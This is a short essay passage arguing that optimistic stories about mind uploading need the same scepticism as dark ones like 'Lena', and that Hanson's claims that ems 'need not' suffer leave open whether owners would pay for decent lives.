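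Pleasant stories about uploading need the same discount as unpleasant ones. Someone who dismisses "Lena" as fiction but still expects a happy digital afterlife has corrected only half of the bias. A story about such an afterlife will usually follow someone who chose to upload and can afford it, and is unlikely to show the copies who do the accounts. Hanson's reassurances aren't fiction, but they also need careful reading. He writes that ems "need not" suffer and "could" have good entertainment and a long retirement. This shows that owners could give ems decent lives, but it doesn't show whether owners would choose to pay for them.
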